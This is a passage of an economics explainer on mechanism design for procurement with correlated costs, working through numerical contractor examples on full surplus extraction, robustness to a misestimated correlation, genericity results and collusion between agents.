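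Robert also changed the assumption that agents care only about their average profit. Suppose a contractor demands extra pay equal to 0.01 times the variance of its profit. At q = 0.8, the bonus and penalty in the full lottery differ by 66.67, which gives a variance of about 711, so the buyer must pay an honest high-cost contractor an extra 7.11. A low-cost liar would receive the same extra pay but face the same variance, so the lottery still deters it. The contractor earns no rent, although the buyer pays more than the cost of the work. Since the two types are equally common, paying 7.11 to high-cost contractors is cheaper than leaving a rent of 40 to low-cost ones.

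At q = 0.55, removing the rent of 40 would require a swing of 400 and extra pay of 396, so it isn't worthwhile. The buyer does best with a swing of about 20, which leaves a rent of about 38. As the correlation weakens, the best swing shrinks towards zero and the rent again changes smoothly. With risk-neutral agents, the best swing grows without limit. Danau and Vinella note that a cap on losses can be regarded as extreme risk aversion, since the agent accepts any risk up to a point and none beyond it.

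Risk-averse agents can still lose their entire rent. *An optimal auction with correlated values and risk aversion* (2005) considers buyers with two possible values and an aversion to risk that doesn't change with their wealth. The best auction for a risk-neutral seller leaves these buyers no surplus whenever the correlation exceeds one third, however risk-averse they are. For the two contractors, a correlation of one third would mean that their costs were equal two times in three. But a sufficiently risk-averse seller would not extract the full surplus at any positive correlation, even from risk-neutral buyers, because doing so makes the seller's own income vary, as the buyer's total payment does in the contractor example.

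According to *Dynamic Yardstick Regulation*, risk aversion and limited liability probably matter little for large regulated firms, because their shareholders hold many other investments and the firms can pay large penalties. The paper's example is California's attempt to have electricity companies charged $9 billion. That is weak evidence that large penalties can be collected, since the companies included Enron, which was already bankrupt. A firm's managers may also fear losses more than its shareholders do, because managers can't spread their careers across many firms.

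High stakes can't fully explain why principals don't use these schemes. Amarante (2003), in *Extraction of the Surplus in Standard Auctions*, reports that Jacques Crémer wouldn't use one of his own auctions to sell something and was puzzled by his own reluctance. Crémer thought the danger of very high payments was "not good enough" as a reason, since sellers use ordinary auctions even where correlation is strong. The contractor example supports his view, since at q = 0.9 the penalty is only 45 on a job worth 100 to the contractor, which many contractors could afford.

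### Payments that depend only on bids

Amarante offers another explanation, which is that payments in ordinary auctions depend only on the bids. A bid reveals what the object is worth to a bidder but leaves out much of what the bidder knows, such as whether a rival seems keen. In Crémer and McLean's auction with separate lotteries, a bidder also chooses a lottery, and its payment may depend on the others' bids and lottery choices. Amarante proves that full extraction generally fails if the seller can use only the bids.

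In the earlier example of soft ground and a good crew, no lottery based on the neighbour's cost could deter both low-cost types. The buyer might be able to separate them if the neighbour also reported whether its own ground was soft, but a rule that uses only costs ignores this information.

Amarante's exact condition, that each valuation must go with a single set of beliefs, is too strict when there are three or more possible bids, as the earlier example with four types and three reports shows. Amarante's broader conclusion still holds, because a few bidders with extreme beliefs are enough for another bidder's beliefs to fall between theirs. But if those bidders are rare, as contractors with a good crew were, the seller may lose little.

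### Repeated dealings

When the same parties deal repeatedly, the ratchet effect gives agents a further reason to hide a low cost. Suppose a contractor builds one section a year for two years, its cost is either 60 or 100 in both years, and the buyer can't promise in the first year what it will pay in the second. Once the buyer knows that the cost is 60, it will offer only 60. A buyer with no other contractor for comparison would have to pay a low-cost contractor 140 in the first year to get it to reveal its cost, which is 60 for the work plus 40 in rent for each of the two years. A high-cost contractor could then claim a low cost, collect 140 for work that costs 100, and refuse the second job.

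In *Dynamic Yardstick Regulation*, Faure-Grimaud and Reiche show that correlated reports solve this problem if there is no limit on penalties. At q = 0.8, the buyer doubles the bonus in the first year's lottery to 26.67 and the penalty to 106.67. A low-cost contractor that reports a high cost now expects to lose 80, which cancels its gain over the two years. In the second year the buyer knows both contractors' costs and pays exactly those costs. No contractor receives a large payment in advance, so none can take the money and leave. The method works for any number of years and any correlation other than zero.

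Faure-Grimaud and Reiche suggest that this may explain why regulators often reimburse costs and seldom use yardsticks, since one comparison at the start is enough. But their model takes costs as given. A real firm that could count on reimbursement from the second year on would have little reason to keep its costs down. Ofwat repeats its comparison every five years.

Imposing the whole penalty in the first year also makes a cap more likely to bind. If the contractor can lose at most 100 in any year, the penalty of 106.67 is impossible, but a two-year contract can impose 53.33 in each year. With that cap, a series of one-year contracts removes the rent only if q is at least 0.833, while a two-year contract needs a q of only 0.625.

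Such a contract stays in force even if the parties are free to renegotiate it. When the contractors' reports differ, the high-cost one loses money in the second year and would like to leave, but the buyer holds it to the contract. When both report high costs, the buyer would like to pay less, but the contractors refuse. Without a contract covering both years, the buyer would not offer the second bonus and the contractor would not accept the second penalty.

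Spreading the penalty helps only if the limit applies to each year's loss. A contractor with 100 in the bank and no other income can't pay 53.33 twice. Spreading also requires a contract that stops a loss-making contractor from leaving, so it doesn't help where agents have the right to quit.

Faure-Grimaud and Reiche show that a regulator can use a competitor that doesn't yet exist. Suppose a contractor works alone for two years, with a one-in-ten chance that a second contractor arrives in the second year. The buyer could wait and compare a high cost report with the newcomer's, but this would happen so rarely that the penalty would have to be 1,067. The buyer can instead charge a first-year fee of 106.67 for reporting a high cost, then pay the contractor 1,333 if a newcomer arrives and also reports a high cost. An honest high-cost contractor has an 8% chance of that payment and breaks even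 on average, while a liar has a 2% chance and loses 80 on average.

The fee keeps the largest loss small by spreading losses over every outcome except one. In Gary-Bobo and Spiegel's model, too, the scheme that demands the least of the firm rewards it in one state and imposes the same loss in every other state. The contractor has already paid the fee, so it can't avoid it by leaving. But it has to trust the buyer to pay 1,333 a year later, when the buyer has nothing more to learn from the contractor.

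## When the assumed correlation is wrong

The buyer's bonus and penalty depend on q, the probability that the two contractors' costs are equal. The buyer has to estimate q, and the contractors may know it better. Suppose the buyer uses the lottery designed for q = 0.8, which adds 13.33 to a high-cost contractor's payment if the other contractor also reports a high cost and deducts 53.33 if it doesn't. If q is really 0.7, an honest high-cost contractor expects

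$$0.7\times 13.33-0.3\times 53.33=-6.67$$

so it refuses the work, and the buyer loses a section on which it would have gained 100. A low-cost contractor that claims a high cost expects to gain 6.67, so it lies. If q is really 0.9, the honest high-cost contractor gains 6.67 and the liar loses 6.67.

For any assumed value q and true value q′, the honest high-cost contractor's expected profit is

$$q'\,\frac{40(1-q)}{2q-1}-(1-q')\,\frac{40q}{2q-1}=\frac{40}{2q-1}\,(q'-q)$$

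A low-cost firm that lies about its cost expects the same amount with the opposite sign. Each unit of error in q therefore shifts the expected payment by 40/(2q − 1), which is also the difference between the bonus and the penalty. This is 66.67 at q = 0.8 and 2,000 at q = 0.51, where an error of only 0.01 shifts the expected payment by 20.

A weak correlation therefore requires much more data. With 100 earlier pairs of contractors, the standard error of the estimate is 0.04 at q = 0.8, and an error of that size is worth 2.67 to a contractor. At q = 0.51 the standard error is 0.05, and an error of that size is worth 100. The buyer would need about 140,000 pairs to reduce that to 2.67. A cap on losses makes mistakes less costly by limiting the swing in payments, but it also leaves the contractor more rent.

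### Designing for the weakest plausible correlation

If the buyer is sure that q is at least 0.7, it can use the lottery designed for q = 0.7, which has a bonus of 30 and a penalty of 70. An honest high-cost contractor then never expects a loss, and a low-cost contractor that lies never expects a gain. The table compares this lottery with the one for q = 0.8.

| True q | Lottery for 0.8: honest high-cost contractor | Lottery for 0.8: low-cost liar | Lottery for 0.7: honest high-cost contractor | Lottery for 0.7: low-cost liar |
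|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −6.67 | +6.67 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | +10 | −10 |
| 0.9 | +6.67 | −6.67 | +20 | −20 |

If q is really 0.8, the cautious lottery leaves an honest high-cost contractor a rent of 10. Half of all contractors have high costs, so the average rent is 5. Under a flat price of 100, the average rent is 20, and it goes to low-cost contractors instead.

Caution costs the buyer much more when it can't rule out a weak correlation. A buyer that is sure only that q is at least 0.55 has to offer a bonus of 180 and a penalty of 220. If q turns out to be 0.8, an honest high-cost contractor expects to gain 100, and the average rent is 50. The buyer would have done better to pay everyone a flat 100. At a true q of 0.8, the cautious lottery is cheaper than the flat price only if the buyer can rule out values below 0.6.

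Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2018), in *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction*, study this kind of caution in general. They let each type hold any belief in some set. The principal knows the set but not the belief, so its contracts must be acceptable to honest agents and unattractive to liars under every belief in the set. Full extraction then means each type breaks even under at least one of its possible beliefs. The lottery for 0.7 meets this definition, even though it leaves a contractor 20 when q is 0.9.

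Their condition is a version of convex independence for sets. It requires that no belief one type might hold is a weighted average of beliefs the other types might hold. If q is between 0.7 and 0.9, a low-cost contractor puts the chance of a low-cost neighbour between 0.7 and 0.9, and a high-cost contractor puts it between 0.1 and 0.3. These ranges don't overlap, so the condition holds. The earlier geometric argument still works, except that the wall now separates two shapes instead of a shape and a point.

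A little uncertainty therefore does not harm extraction in this sense. Lopomo and colleagues illustrate this by giving weight 1 − ε to the principal's estimate of an agent's belief and weight ε to any belief at all. At q = 0.8, the two contractors' ranges of possible beliefs do not overlap as long as ε is below 0.375. At q = 0.55, they meet once ε reaches about 0.09.

If the two types' ranges of beliefs overlap, the buyer has to offer both types the same contract. Each type must prefer its own contract under every belief it might hold, so the two contracts must have the same expected value under any belief the types share. The neighbour's report has only two possible values here, so two contracts with the same expected value at two different probabilities must pay the same after each report. With more possible reports, the argument works only if the shared beliefs vary in enough directions.

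If the buyer's own estimate is also among the high-cost type's possible beliefs, the best single contract is the flat price of 100. Lopomo and colleagues regard this as an advantage of their explanation, because theories based on risk aversion or limited liability can also explain why agents keep some rent but typically predict complicated contracts that nobody uses.

This definition of full extraction is loose, though. A buyer that is sure only that q is at least 0.51 can satisfy it with a swing of 2,000, but an honest high-cost contractor would gain 580 if q were 0.8. The buyer should therefore also check how much rent a robust contract might leave.

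The sets can also represent the agents' own uncertainty. A contractor that thinks q could be anything from 0.7 to 0.9 may be unable to rank two contracts because one is better at 0.7 and the other at 0.9. If the buyer needs only to ensure that no other contract is better than the intended one under every belief in the contractor's set, then extraction requires only that one belief can be picked from each type's set so that the picked beliefs satisfy ordinary convex independence. But a contractor that can't rank two contracts might choose the one the buyer didn't intend.

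### Learning the correlation from past cases

The buyer might instead learn about q from earlier jobs whose costs it did observe, perhaps through an audit. *Optimal Auctions for Correlated Buyers with Sampling* (Fu, Haghpanah and colleagues, 2018) shows that estimating q and using the corresponding lottery can waste data.

The example has two bidders and two candidate distributions for their values. Both values come from a distribution in which a value is at least k with probability 1/k, for whole numbers k up to some limit h. A seller facing one such bidder earns 1 on average at any whole-number price up to h, although the average value is about 7.5 when h is 1,000. With a small probability ε, the higher value goes to bidder 1 under one candidate distribution and to bidder 2 under the other. Otherwise it goes to a random bidder.

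Telling the candidate distributions apart takes on the order of 1/ε² samples, or 10,000 if ε is 0.01. If the seller knew which distribution was correct, it could extract the full surplus, which grows without limit as h increases. Without samples, any auction that bidders would accept under both distributions earns at most a fixed amount under at least one of them, however large h is. A seller that guesses wrong may also offer terms under which some bidders expect to lose money.

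Fu and colleagues avoid guessing by making each lottery payment depend on the other agents' reports and on randomly drawn past cases. For their two distributions, one past case is enough.

Suppose the buyer knows that q is either 0.7 or 0.9. It pays each contractor 100 plus one lottery, whatever the contractor reports. After hearing the reports, it draws an earlier pair of contractors at random, checks whether their costs were equal, and makes these adjustments:

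| | Earlier pair's costs were equal | Earlier pair's costs differed |
|---|---|---|
| Other contractor reports high | −7.50 | +117.50 |
| Other contractor reports low | −32.50 | −157.50 |

The buyer doesn't have to find out whether q is 0.7 or 0.9, because the rows average out to the right stakes for either value. The top row averages +30 and the bottom row −70 if q is 0.7, and they average +5 and −45 if q is 0.9.

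In general, Fu and colleagues prove that m − d + 1 samples are enough for m candidate distributions, where d is the dimension of the space that the candidates span, and that in the worst case fewer are not enough. If no candidate is a linear combination of the others, d equals m and one sample is enough. In the contractor example, the probabilities for any third value of q are a linear combination of those for the first two, so d stays at 2 and m candidate values require m − 1 samples.

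This explains why an infinite family of distributions is harder. If q is really 0.8, which is not on the buyer's list, the lottery in the table pays a low-cost contractor 57.50 on average for work that costs 60, so the contractor refuses. A second sample would let the buyer add 0.8 to the list, but a range of values contains infinitely many candidates, and the buyer cannot fit them all exactly with any finite number of samples. Fu and colleagues leave open whether finitely many samples could suffice for some infinite families.

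In the contractor example they can, if the buyer attaches the lottery only to reports of high cost. A single lottery has to give both types exactly their costs, whereas a separate one can make a liar lose more than 40. Suppose the buyer adds 100 if the other contractor reports a high cost and the earlier pair's costs differed, and deducts 100 if the other reports a low cost and the earlier pair's costs were equal. In all other cases it pays a flat 100. An honest high-cost contractor's expected gain from the lottery is

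$$100\,q(1-q)-100\,(1-q)q=0$$

whatever q is. A low-cost liar expects

$$100\,(1-q)^2-100\,q^2=-100\,(2q-1)$$

which is a loss of at least 40 whenever q is at least 0.7. With one past case, the buyer can remove the whole rent across the range, whereas the cautious lottery left a high-cost contractor 10 at q = 0.8.

This scheme works only if the contractors do not know which past case the buyer will draw, because an honest high-cost contractor that knew the earlier costs were equal would face only a penalty. They must also believe that the past cases resemble their own. If a contractor thinks q is 0.8 for past pairs but 0.7 for itself and its neighbour, it expects to lose 10 by reporting a high cost honestly.

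Fu and colleagues suspect that full extraction looks unrealistic because of the interim participation constraint and the assumption that agents know the distribution precisely. They conclude that the seller's precise knowledge of the distribution may not be the main reason. A buyer can learn from past costs how often costs match, but not what a contractor believes about its neighbour.

### The same beliefs with different costs

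A buyer may be unable to extract the full surplus even if it knows every agent's beliefs. A lottery separates two types only if they disagree about its expected value. If a contractor with a cost of 60 and one with a cost of 100 have the same beliefs about the neighbour, every lottery is worth the same to both. The cheaper contractor can then choose the contract meant for the other and keep the difference of 40.

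Neeman pointed out in 2004 that full extraction is possible only if an agent's own cost or value can be worked out from the agent's beliefs about the others. He called this property "beliefs determine preferences." Heifetz and Neeman's general proof for auctions follows the same reasoning as the contractor example. If two bidders have the same beliefs but different values, the one with the higher value can always imitate the other and keep some surplus.

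A firm may have a cost advantage that is unrelated to its neighbours' costs. Suppose a contractor's cost is 60 on soft ground and 100 on hard ground, and the two contractors have the same kind of ground with probability 0.8. Half of the contractors also have idle machinery that lowers their cost by 10, independently of everything else. A contractor on soft ground has the same beliefs about its neighbour whether its cost is 60 or 50. The buyer must therefore pay it the same amount on average in either case, and that amount must be at least 60 to cover the higher cost.

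The average rent under a flat price of 100 is 25. If the buyer asks each contractor only about its ground and uses the lottery for q = 0.8, it removes all the rent due to the ground, an advantage that neighbours share. Contractors with idle machinery, which is a private advantage, still keep 10, so the average rent falls to 5.

The loss can be much larger in decisions that need many people's agreement. Heifetz and Neeman describe Neeman's example of a group deciding whether to provide a public good that is always worth providing. When beliefs don't determine preferences, the probability that the group can provide the good falls to zero as the group grows. The surplus that a principal could extract also disappears, even though providing the good would still create a surplus.

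The property is weaker than convex independence, because a type's beliefs can be unique and still lie between those of other types. In the earlier example, the ordinary contractor's beliefs lay halfway between those of two low-cost contractors, one on soft ground and one with a good crew. No lottery meant for the ordinary contractor could deter both of them from posing as ordinary.

Guo (2019), in *Mechanism Design with Ambiguous Transfers*, shows how a principal could remove the gain from lying by keeping part of the contract secret. Suppose the buyer tells contractors that it has chosen one of two lotteries for ordinary contractors, but not which one. One pays 66.67 if the neighbour reports a high cost and charges 66.67 if it reports a low one, and the other does the reverse. An ordinary contractor breaks even on average under both. Any low-cost contractor that claimed to be ordinary would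 lose 40 on average under one and gain 40 under the other. If it judges a contract by the worst case, it has nothing to gain by lying.

Guo proves that secrecy of this kind can guarantee full extraction if and only if every agent's beliefs determine its preferences. The method depends heavily on agents assuming the worst about what is kept secret. If a low-cost contractor thought the two lotteries equally likely, it would expect to break even on them and so keep the full 40 by lying.

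### Whether full extraction is the normal case

Economists call a property *generic* if it holds except in unusual cases, but they define "unusual" in several ways. The definition they choose determines whether it is a coincidence or the normal case for two types to have the same beliefs but different costs, and therefore whether full extraction is a serious prediction about the world or a mathematical curiosity.

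With a fixed, finite number of types, as in Crémer and McLean's work, convex independence almost always holds if there are enough possible reports. In such a model, two types would have identical beliefs only by coincidence.

Heifetz and Neeman object to fixing the number of types. A *prior* is a list of the probabilities of all combinations of types, and they argue that if two priors are plausible, a mixture of them should be too. Suppose the buyer is 99% sure that the original two-contractor model is right and puts 1% probability on the version with idle machinery. The combined model includes every type from both, including types with the same beliefs but different costs, so full extraction is impossible. The same is true for any positive probability on the second model.

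Heifetz and Neeman prove that a mixture of two priors has the property that beliefs determine preferences only if both priors have it. The priors with this property are therefore like one face of a cube, which has no volume and contains a point strictly between two points of the cube only if it contains both of them. Ordinary volume isn't available in the infinite-dimensional space of priors, so they use a substitute called *shyness*. They take a straight line from a prior with the property to one without it, and show that no line in that direction contains more than one prior with the property. Since full extraction needs the property, the priors that allow it are a negligible set in this sense.

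Their theorem doesn't contradict Crémer and McLean, whose set of models isn't closed under mixing. A mixture of two models with two types per agent generally has four types per agent, so it falls outside the original set.

The theorem also gives little information about how much rent is at stake. In the mixture with 99% weight on the original model, the rent averages 5 in 1% of cases, or 0.05 overall. Heifetz and Neeman note that under a generic prior the principal can't extract all of the surplus, but the share left over may be tiny. They conjecture that for any small fixed share, the priors that let a principal extract all but that share are not negligible, and neither are the priors that don't.

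Chen and Xiong (2013), in *Genericity and Robustness of Full Surplus Extraction*, reach the opposite conclusion using a topological definition, under which a property is generic if the cases that have it include a *residual* set. A set is residual if it contains the intersection of countably many open, dense sets. A set is dense if every case has a member of the set arbitrarily close to it, and open if any small enough change to a member gives another member.

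Extraction does well by this standard because a very small change to the model can make it possible. The two contractors on soft ground, with costs of 60 and 50, both put the chance of a low-cost neighbour at 0.8. If one of them puts it at 0.801 instead, their beliefs differ, and a lottery can in principle separate them. But to make their average payments differ by 10 when their probabilities differ by 0.001, the buyer needs a lottery whose payments vary by 10,000 depending on the neighbour's cost. Extraction may therefore work in these nearby models only with penalties that no real firm could pay.

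Both theorems can be true because a set can be large in the topological sense and have almost no volume. For example, the fractions between 0 and 1 can be put in a numbered list. If we put an interval of length 0.0005 around the first fraction, one of length 0.00025 around the second, and keep halving the length, the intervals together form an open set that comes arbitrarily close to every number between 0 and 1, yet their total length is at most 0.001. Heifetz and Neeman observe that priors with the property and priors without it are both dense, so there are examples of each kind arbitrarily close to any prior.

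### Which kind of uncertainty matters

Chen and Xiong prove that a suitable mechanism that extracts nearly all the surplus under one prior also does so under every prior close enough to it. This bears more directly on the buyer's problem than the fact that the result is generic. *The Generic Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction* (Gizatulina and Hellwig, 2017) explains that the mechanism starts from a model with finitely many types and then leaves each agent a little extra money, so that most agents are still willing to take part if the model is slightly wrong. The mechanism excludes the few who would still lose, and the principal gives up little on average because they are rare.

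Heifetz and Neeman had conjectured that a mechanism designed to be optimal for one prior would do much worse under some priors arbitrarily close to it. Even if that is true, a slightly more generous mechanism can still do well under those priors. A contract that pays a contractor exactly 60 loses the contractor if its cost is really 60.01, but one that pays 61 leaves a margin for error and keeps the contractor.

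That margin depends on the correlation. A buyer that estimates q at 0.8 and is willing to leave an honest high-cost contractor 4 can design for q = 0.75, which tolerates an error of 0.05. If its estimate is 0.51, the same 4 covers an error of less than 0.002. A theorem that guarantees success "close enough" to the assumed prior therefore doesn't establish that a real buyer can get that close.

Excluding agents isn't always possible. Gizatulina and Hellwig point out that nobody can keep one resident from benefiting from clean air or a flood barrier. They extend McAfee and Reny's analysis to avoid exclusion, and show that nearly full extraction from every type is topologically generic even with infinitely many types. The result holds for many ways of measuring the distance between beliefs.

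The topological result needs infinitely many possible reports from the other agents, because beliefs then have enough dimensions in which to differ. Gizatulina and Hellwig show that if beliefs vary in only finitely many dimensions and there are enough types, there is an open set of cases in which some type's beliefs are an average of other types' beliefs. A buyer that sorts reports into a few categories is in this position, so the topological result gives it little reassurance.

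The dispute is also about which collections of models to count. Barelli (2009) argued in *On the Genericity of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design* that extraction is generically impossible even without mixtures, provided the number of types isn't fixed. Gizatulina and Hellwig report that Chen and Xiong later found an error in the analysis. They also argue that the collections of models covered by Heifetz and Neeman's theorem are unusual in the topological sense.

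Despite this disagreement, Gizatulina and Hellwig agree with Heifetz and Neeman that full extraction is unlikely in practice. Their reason is that the principal does not know what the agents believe, whereas Heifetz and Neeman emphasise how special the required beliefs are. The contractor example gives reason to take both explanations seriously. Idle machinery leaves a rent even when the buyer knows every belief, and the buyer can lose a contractor by misestimating q even when beliefs determine costs exactly.

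Lopomo and colleagues avoid the argument over definitions by allowing each type to hold a set of beliefs. Full extraction is then neither generically possible nor generically impossible, under either the topological definition or the one based on volume. Some collections of belief sets allow extraction and others rule it out, and both results survive any small change to the collection. Whether extraction is possible therefore depends on how uncertain the principal is about agents' beliefs, which the principal can at least try to find out.

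### Beliefs about other agents' beliefs

A contractor's payment depends on what its neighbour reports, which depends on what the neighbour believes. So each contractor must know that q is 0.8 and be confident that the other knows it too.

When both stakes in the lottery for q = 0.8 are raised by a tenth, a low-cost contractor that believes q is 0.8 expects to lose 4 by lying, but one that believes q is 0.7 still expects to gain about 3.33. A low-cost contractor may know that q is 0.8 but think there is a one-in-ten chance that a low-cost neighbour believes it is 0.7. It then puts the probability of a high report from the neighbour at 0.28 instead of 0.2, which turns its expected loss from lying into an expected gain of about 1.87. It therefore lies even though its own estimate of the correlation is correct, and a neighbour that suspects it has these doubts has a reason to lie too.

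The common prior assumption excludes many such doubts. Heifetz and Neeman keep it partly because it is standard and partly because the answer would be immediate without it. In a model that allows every possible belief about costs, about others' beliefs and so on, any cost can occur with any beliefs, so cost cannot be inferred from beliefs and full extraction is impossible. Amarante's objection to payments based only on bids also applies here, since a contract can usually use only part of this hierarchy of beliefs.

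A principal can respond by using rules that work whatever agents believe about one another. Zhou (2025) studies a designer who is unsure of those beliefs. For a choice between two alternatives without payments, Zhou finds that voting rules under which honesty is a dominant strategy are robustly optimal, in particular generalised forms of majority voting. A flat price for the contractors is also a rule of this kind, because a contractor's payment does not depend on what it thinks about its neighbour.

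Such rules achieve less than a rule that relies on a correct model could. Hellwig (2021) considers public goods whose value to each person depends partly on a shock that affects everyone. If the organiser's model is right, there is a rule that provides the good efficiently and balances the budget. But no rule that does both also keeps honesty in everyone's interest when the assumed probabilities are wrong.

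### Agents that do not reason as the model assumes

So far, each contractor has used its own cost to predict its neighbour's. A contractor that doesn't make this inference might put the chance of a low-cost neighbour at one half, whatever its own cost. It would then respond to the original lottery for q = 0.8 as if q were 0.5, even though the true value is 0.8. An honest high-cost contractor would expect to lose 20 and refuse the work, while a low-cost contractor would expect to gain 20 by lying.

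Other departures from the model help the buyer. Pastrian (2021), in *Surplus Extraction with Behavioral Types*, assumes that some types always report honestly, whatever the incentives. The buyer doesn't have to deter these types from lying but still has to stop strategic agents from imitating them. Full extraction is possible if the strategic types' beliefs satisfy convex independence among themselves and no honest type's beliefs are an average of strategic types' beliefs.

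In the secrecy example, it matters whether contractors with a good crew are honest. If they always tell the truth, the buyer can extract the full surplus with the lottery that deters contractors on soft ground. That lottery would reward those with a good crew for posing as ordinary, but honest ones never do.

If the ordinary contractors are the ones who always tell the truth, nothing improves, because the other two types can still imitate them. Pastrian shows that the principal can avoid this problem if the honest type's cost is no higher than the matching average of the strategic types' costs. That condition fails here, because the ordinary contractor's cost is 100 and the others' costs average 60.

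Pastrian treats perfectly honest types as the best-case benchmark for the principal. The principal also has to know which types are honest. If the buyer wrongly relies on contractors with a good crew to be honest, each of them can pose as ordinary and keep 80, twice what it would have earned under a flat price.

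## Collusion and false reports

In the two-contractor scheme, neither contractor gains by lying if the other tells the truth. But the buyer never sees the costs, so it can't distinguish two matching lies from two honest reports of a high cost. Contractors can end up telling such lies with or without an agreement.

### Two lies that match

At q = 0.8, a contractor that reports a high cost receives 113.33 if its neighbour does the same and 46.67 if it doesn't. One that reports a low cost receives 60. If each contractor expects the other to report a high cost whatever its true cost, it can be sure of receiving 113.33 by doing the same, for a profit of 53.33 if its own cost is low and 13.33 if it is high. Neither type could do better by reporting a low cost.

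Always reporting a high cost is therefore also an equilibrium, and both types prefer it to the honest equilibrium, which leaves them nothing. Each contractor only has to expect the other to lie, so they don't need to meet, sign anything or pay each other.

The buyer ends up worse off than if it had ignored the neighbour and paid a flat 100. A weaker correlation makes the fraud more lucrative, because the scheme then needs a larger bonus for matching reports of high cost:

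| Probability that costs are equal (q) | Payment per section if both always report high | Buyer's gain on a section worth 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 105 | 95 |
| 0.8 | 113.33 | 86.67 |
| 0.6 | 180 | 20 |
| 0.55 | 280 | −80 |
| 0.501 | 10,080 | −9,880 |

Below a q of about 0.58, the buyer pays more for each section than it is worth.

Higher stakes make the honest equilibrium more robust but also raise the reward for lying together. With the original stakes, a low-cost contractor is exactly indifferent between honesty and lying, so the slightest suspicion that its neighbour might lie makes it lie too. If the buyer raises the stakes by a tenth, the contractor stays honest until it thinks a low-cost neighbour has about a 7% chance of lying. With stakes ten times as large, it stays honest up to 67.5%, but if both lie, each receives 233. Beyond 75%, no stakes are high enough to keep it honest,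 because the neighbour is then so likely to report a high cost that a liar faces better odds than an honest high-cost contractor was supposed to face.

*Explicit and Implicit Incentives for Multiple Agents* (Glover, 2012) traces the problem to a 1984 paper by Demski and Sappington on two risk-averse managers. Under the contract that was best for their employer, both managers preferred a second equilibrium in which they always produced the output meant for a high-cost manager.

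### Removing the bad equilibrium

The single lottery pays each of the two contractors according to the *other's* report alone, so neither has a reason to lie. Glover shows that a small adjustment makes honesty strictly the best choice, whatever the other contractor does. Suppose the buyer cancels 1% of the sections whose contractors report a high cost, and takes 0.80 off the payment to every contractor that makes such a report. A high-cost contractor saves 1 on average from the cancellations, so it gains 0.20 by reporting a high cost. A low-cost contractor saves only 0.60, so it loses 0.20. Always reporting a high cost is therefore no longer an equilibrium, and the buyer still gains 119.4 per section instead of 120.

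Rules that make honesty an agent's best choice whatever the others do cost more when agents are risk-averse, because they expose the agents to more risk. Demski and Sappington accepted this cost for one of their two managers. Ma, Moore and Turnbull (1988), in *Stopping Agents from "Cheating"*, avoided it by having the principal offer one agent some extra output levels. By choosing one of these levels, the agent signals how much it thinks the other is cheating. The honest equilibrium is then the only one, and it costs the principal no more than before.

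Glover gives a simpler mechanism of the same type, which we can adapt to the contractors. When the first contractor reports a high cost, it may also name a number z below 1. It then wins 20z if its neighbour reports a high cost and loses 80 if the neighbour reports a low one. Against an honest neighbour, the bet is worth

$$0.8\times 20z-0.2\times 80=-16(1-z)$$

which is negative, so an honest pair never uses it. But if low-cost neighbours sometimes lie, high reports become more frequent than 0.8, and the bet is profitable for z close enough to 1. The contractor then wants z to be as close to 1 as possible without reaching it, and no number fits that description. Since it has no best choice, the situation can't be an equilibrium.

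This satisfies the definition of an equilibrium but does not predict what the contractors would do. Matthew Jackson objected in 1992 that most of the mechanisms in this literature relied on tricks of this kind, and Glover agrees that they shed little light on real institutions. Glover's 1994 alternative lets agents confess instead of informing on each other. The principal adds a third output level, between those meant for the two types, and sets its payment so that a low-cost agent always prefers it to the high-cost level and a high-cost agent never does. A low-cost agent therefore never claims to be high-cost. Once the other agent realises this, it can do no better than report honestly too. The argument assumes only that agents avoid choices that are worse in every case, and that each knows the other does so. The principal gets less than its target payoff, but can make the shortfall as small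 as it likes.

Exact full extraction is harder to protect against unwanted equilibria. Brusco (1998), in *Unique Implementation of the Full Surplus Extraction Outcome in Auctions*, gives an example with correlated types in which no mechanism makes full extraction the only Bayesian equilibrium outcome. In the standard auction model, Brusco rules out the unwanted equilibria by having the bidders act in sequence. This works if each bidder responds sensibly to earlier moves, a stronger assumption about behaviour than the original scheme needed.

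Like the original scheme, the repairs depend on having the right value of q. If q is actually 0.85, the bet above is worth up to 5 to a high-cost contractor whose neighbour is honest. That contractor then has no best choice, so the honest equilibrium disappears along with the false one.

A buyer that knows little about the correlation may do better to ignore it. Glover describes a 2009 model, written with Arya and others, in which a buyer must set its rules for awarding a single job to one of two suppliers before it learns q. It knows only that q is equally likely to be anywhere between some minimum and 1. If the minimum is above two thirds, the best rule resembles a Crémer–McLean lottery designed for the minimum. If the minimum is lower, the best rule is essentially a second-price auction, in which the lower bidder gets the job at the higher bid. In that auction, honesty is best for each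 supplier whatever the other does, so the suppliers can't drift into a false-report equilibrium, although they can still agree to rig the bidding.

### Agreements between contractors

The cheap repair leaves the contractors a strong reason to collude. A low-cost contractor that reports a high cost loses 0.20 but raises its neighbour's payment by 66.67. The two could sign an agreement that whoever reports a low cost must pay the other 1. Both would then always report a high cost, so neither would ever have to pay.

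A side contract is an agreement between agents on what to report to the principal and what to pay each other. In *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation*, Laffont and Martimort (2000) work out what a principal can achieve when two agents can sign one. Their principal is a government deciding how much of a public good to provide, and each agent privately places either a high or a low value on it. After the agents learn their own values, the government proposes its mechanism, and each agent accepts or refuses. A third party then proposes a side contract, which sets the reports and payments for each pair of values. If either agent refuses it, they play the government's mechanism without cooperating.

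The third party wants to maximise the agents' total gain. It can enforce the side contract, but it has no money of its own and doesn't know the agents' values. Such a third party usually doesn't exist, since a court would not enforce the agreement. Laffont and Martimort use it to represent whatever holds real coalitions together, such as the prospect of future dealings, and regard their model as an upper limit on what a coalition can achieve.

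They first show that the government loses nothing by considering only mechanisms that the third party has no reason to change. As with the revelation principle, the government can build any manipulation into the mechanism itself. A mechanism must therefore satisfy the usual individual incentive constraints and also *coalition incentive constraints*, which require that no pair of agents can gain in total by sending a false pair of reports.

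The original lottery for q = 0.8 violates these constraints badly. Both sections go ahead in every case, so the contractors' combined costs don't depend on what they report. A coalition therefore claims two high costs, the pair of reports that brings in the most, 226.67.

To prevent this while still building every section, the buyer has to pay the same total for every pair of reports. When the reports differ, it could give the low-cost reporter d more than half the total and the high-cost reporter d less. But any contractor, whatever its cost, would then receive d more by reporting a low cost, regardless of what the other reported. All contractors would report the same thing, and the buyer would learn nothing. So d must be zero, each contractor receives half of a fixed total, and that half must be at least 100 for a high-cost contractor to sign. The buyer therefore pays the flat price again,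 and the average rent returns to 20.

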